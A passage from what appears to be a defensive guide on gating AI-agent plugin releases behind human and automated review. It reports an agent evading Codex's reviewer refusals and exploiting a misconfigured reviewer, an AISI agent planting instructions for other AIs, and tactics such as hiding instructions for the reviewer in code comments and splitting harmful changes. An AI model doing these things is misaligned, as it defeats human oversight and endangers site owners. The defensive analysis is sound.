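    if approval.reviewer is caller:                      refuse
    if not may(approval.reviewer, "approve releases"):   refuse
    approval.used = yes
    record(package, caller, approval)
    release(package)
```

The fingerprint is a short value the service calculates from the package's contents. Changing a single character in the package changes the fingerprint, so the approval is no longer valid. If the approval weren't tied to the fingerprint, an agent could show the reviewer a harmless package and then publish a different one. The approval also works only once and expires, perhaps after a day, so nobody can use it later to republish an old version with known flaws.

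The reviewer approves the release on a page that requires her own login. If the agent can control her browser, it may be able to approve the release itself, so the page should also require something the agent can't do, such as touching a physical security key.

What she sees on that page determines whether she can make a sensible decision. The agent's own summary, "fixes a calendar bug", isn't enough, because the agent may have misunderstood its work or followed hostile text. The service should compare the package with the last published version and show her every changed line. It should also point out anything that deserves special attention:

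- new code that contacts an outside address, creates accounts or handles passwords
- any role check that the update removes or changes
- the number of sites that will receive the update, and whether the developer can withdraw it
- who or what requested the release, and for what reason

If the update contains far more than a calendar fix, she can see the mismatch and refuse it.

Any failure in the approval process blocks the package, whether the reviewer is asleep, the service can't reach its list of approvals, or an automatic reply tells the agent to use its judgement. The same test applies to WordPress's delay for plugin updates. If an update goes out when the delay ends whether or not anyone has looked at it, the delay gives people a chance to object but isn't an approval gate.

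Refusing by default also delays security fixes. Having a second reviewer on call for urgent releases solves this. An automatic exception for anything labelled "security fix" would be a mistake, since an attacker can use that label too.

Finally, the service records who requested the release, what the reviewer saw, and what she decided and when, including refusals. The agent can't edit this record. If a site owner later reports suspicious behaviour, the developer can find out which update caused it and whether the reviewer could have noticed the problem. A run of refused requests may also be the first sign that someone has taken over the agent.

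Many plugins have only one developer, who would also have to be the reviewer. The approval gate still protects against mistakes by the developer's agent, because the agent has its own login and can't approve anything. But it doesn't help if a criminal steals the developer's reviewing login or if the developer turns malicious.

### Reviewing 1,000 requests

If the reviewer approves a malicious update by mistake, the gate releases it. The more requests she has to judge, the more likely this becomes. Suppose agents send her 1,000 requests in a month, and 10 are harmful. She could approve every request without reading it and be right 99% of the time. Each harmless request also makes the next one look more routine, and she may never learn about the harmful ones she approved, which would have given her a reason to read more carefully.

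Time pressure makes this worse. At two minutes per request, reviewing them all would take her about 33 hours. Two minutes is enough to notice a wrong email recipient, but not to understand a few hundred changed lines of code.

Suppose that under these conditions she catches 60% of the harmful requests. She stops six and misses four.

Now suppose the system sends her only the 50 requests with the highest impact, which include eight of the 10 harmful ones. She has more time for each and catches 95% of the harmful ones, so on average she stops 7.6 of the eight and misses 0.4. The two harmful requests she never sees also go through, for a total of 2.4. At 20 minutes each, the 50 reviews take about 17 hours, so fewer harmful requests get through and she spends half the time.

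All these numbers are invented, and the result depends on how well the system picks the 50 requests. Suppose they include only six of the 10 harmful ones. At a 95% catch rate, she then misses 4.3 on average, slightly more than when she reviewed everything. With seven, she misses 3.35, so the selection is worthwhile only if it includes at least seven.

Selecting requests by impact could still be better even when the number of misses is the same, because the misses should do less harm. If the selection works, the two harmful requests outside the 50 should be more like a misleading reply to one customer than a malicious update to 40,000 sites.

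An attacker may try to stay below the threshold by splitting a harmful change into several small ones. In the plugin example, each edit to the agent's own copy looks harmless, and only the release combines them. The release page therefore has to show every change since the last published version, not just the most recent edit.

An organisation can measure how often its reviewers catch harmful requests by occasionally sending them a harmless imitation of one. If the reviewers approve most of these imitations, they are receiving too many requests or the approval page lacks the information they need.

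### Automated review

An AI model can review all 1,000 requests in the time a person needs for a few, and it treats the last the same way as the first. OpenAI's coding software Codex has an AI reviewer called Auto-review. When an agent requests to run certain commands outside its sandbox, a second model, instead of a person, assesses whether they are safe. If it rates them unsafe, Codex blocks them before they run and tells the agent not to try anything similar.

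OpenAI tested what agents do after such a refusal. Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. Astra never tried to get around a refusal. Astra's result is encouraging, but every run began with a refusal, so the test doesn't measure how many dangerous commands Auto-review would wrongly allow. An automated reviewer is also software, and agents may find its flaws, as Sol did in 0.3% of runs.

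Some automated oversight monitors an agent without checking each action before it runs. Gooding notes that the misalignment monitoring OpenAI added for Astra's users runs alongside the agent's work, so a harmful action can finish before anyone intervenes. That is acceptable if the user can undo the action, but a plugin update may already be on thousands of sites when the alert arrives.

OpenAI's tests suggest that an automated monitor can recognise many highly destructive actions from the actions alone, but has difficulty distinguishing some subtle sabotage from honest mistakes. In a plugin update, a monitor can fairly easily recognise new code that sends passwords to an unknown address. A missing role check is harder to judge, because the code is the same whether the agent left the check out on purpose or forgot it. The safest response is to refuse the update in either case.

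Hostile text can also manipulate a language model used as a reviewer. In July, one of AISI's agents tried to plant malicious instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. A comment in a plugin's code could similarly contain instructions for the automated reviewer. If the same model writes and reviews an update, it may miss the same mistake both times.

People have other strengths. The plugin's developer knows that nobody asked for a new login page and can phone a colleague to check an odd request. But people can also be deceived, as the agent in AISI's July runs evidently expected, and unlike software, they get tired.

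It therefore makes sense to combine automated and human review. The automated reviewer can read every request and either refuse it or pass it to a person, but only a person can approve a high-impact one. In the example, suppose a model reads the 950 requests that the human reviewer doesn't see and flags one of the two harmful ones, along with 2% of the harmless ones, or about 19.

| Arrangement | Requests a person reviews | Harmful requests missed |
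|---|---|---|
| A person reviews everything | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| A person reviews the 50 with the highest impact | 50 | 2.4 |
| The same, and a model checks the rest | About 70 | About 1.5 |

The reviewer has 20 more requests to read, and the average number of misses drops by almost one, provided she still catches 95%. If the model flagged 20% of the harmless requests instead, she would have about 240 to read, and her accuracy would probably fall again.

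Neither kind of review replaces a role check. If three of the 10 harmful requests came from callers whose role didn't permit the action, a correct role check would always refuse all three before they reached a reviewer. The release service also needs role checks to determine who may submit a package and whose approval counts.

Human review also can't cover requests that bypass the approval step. If the publishing service accepts packages from any logged-in user, an attacker can send one there directly, and no reviewer will see it. A role check on the service can block users who don't have the right to submit packages, but a reviewer still has to judge the contents of packages from users who do.
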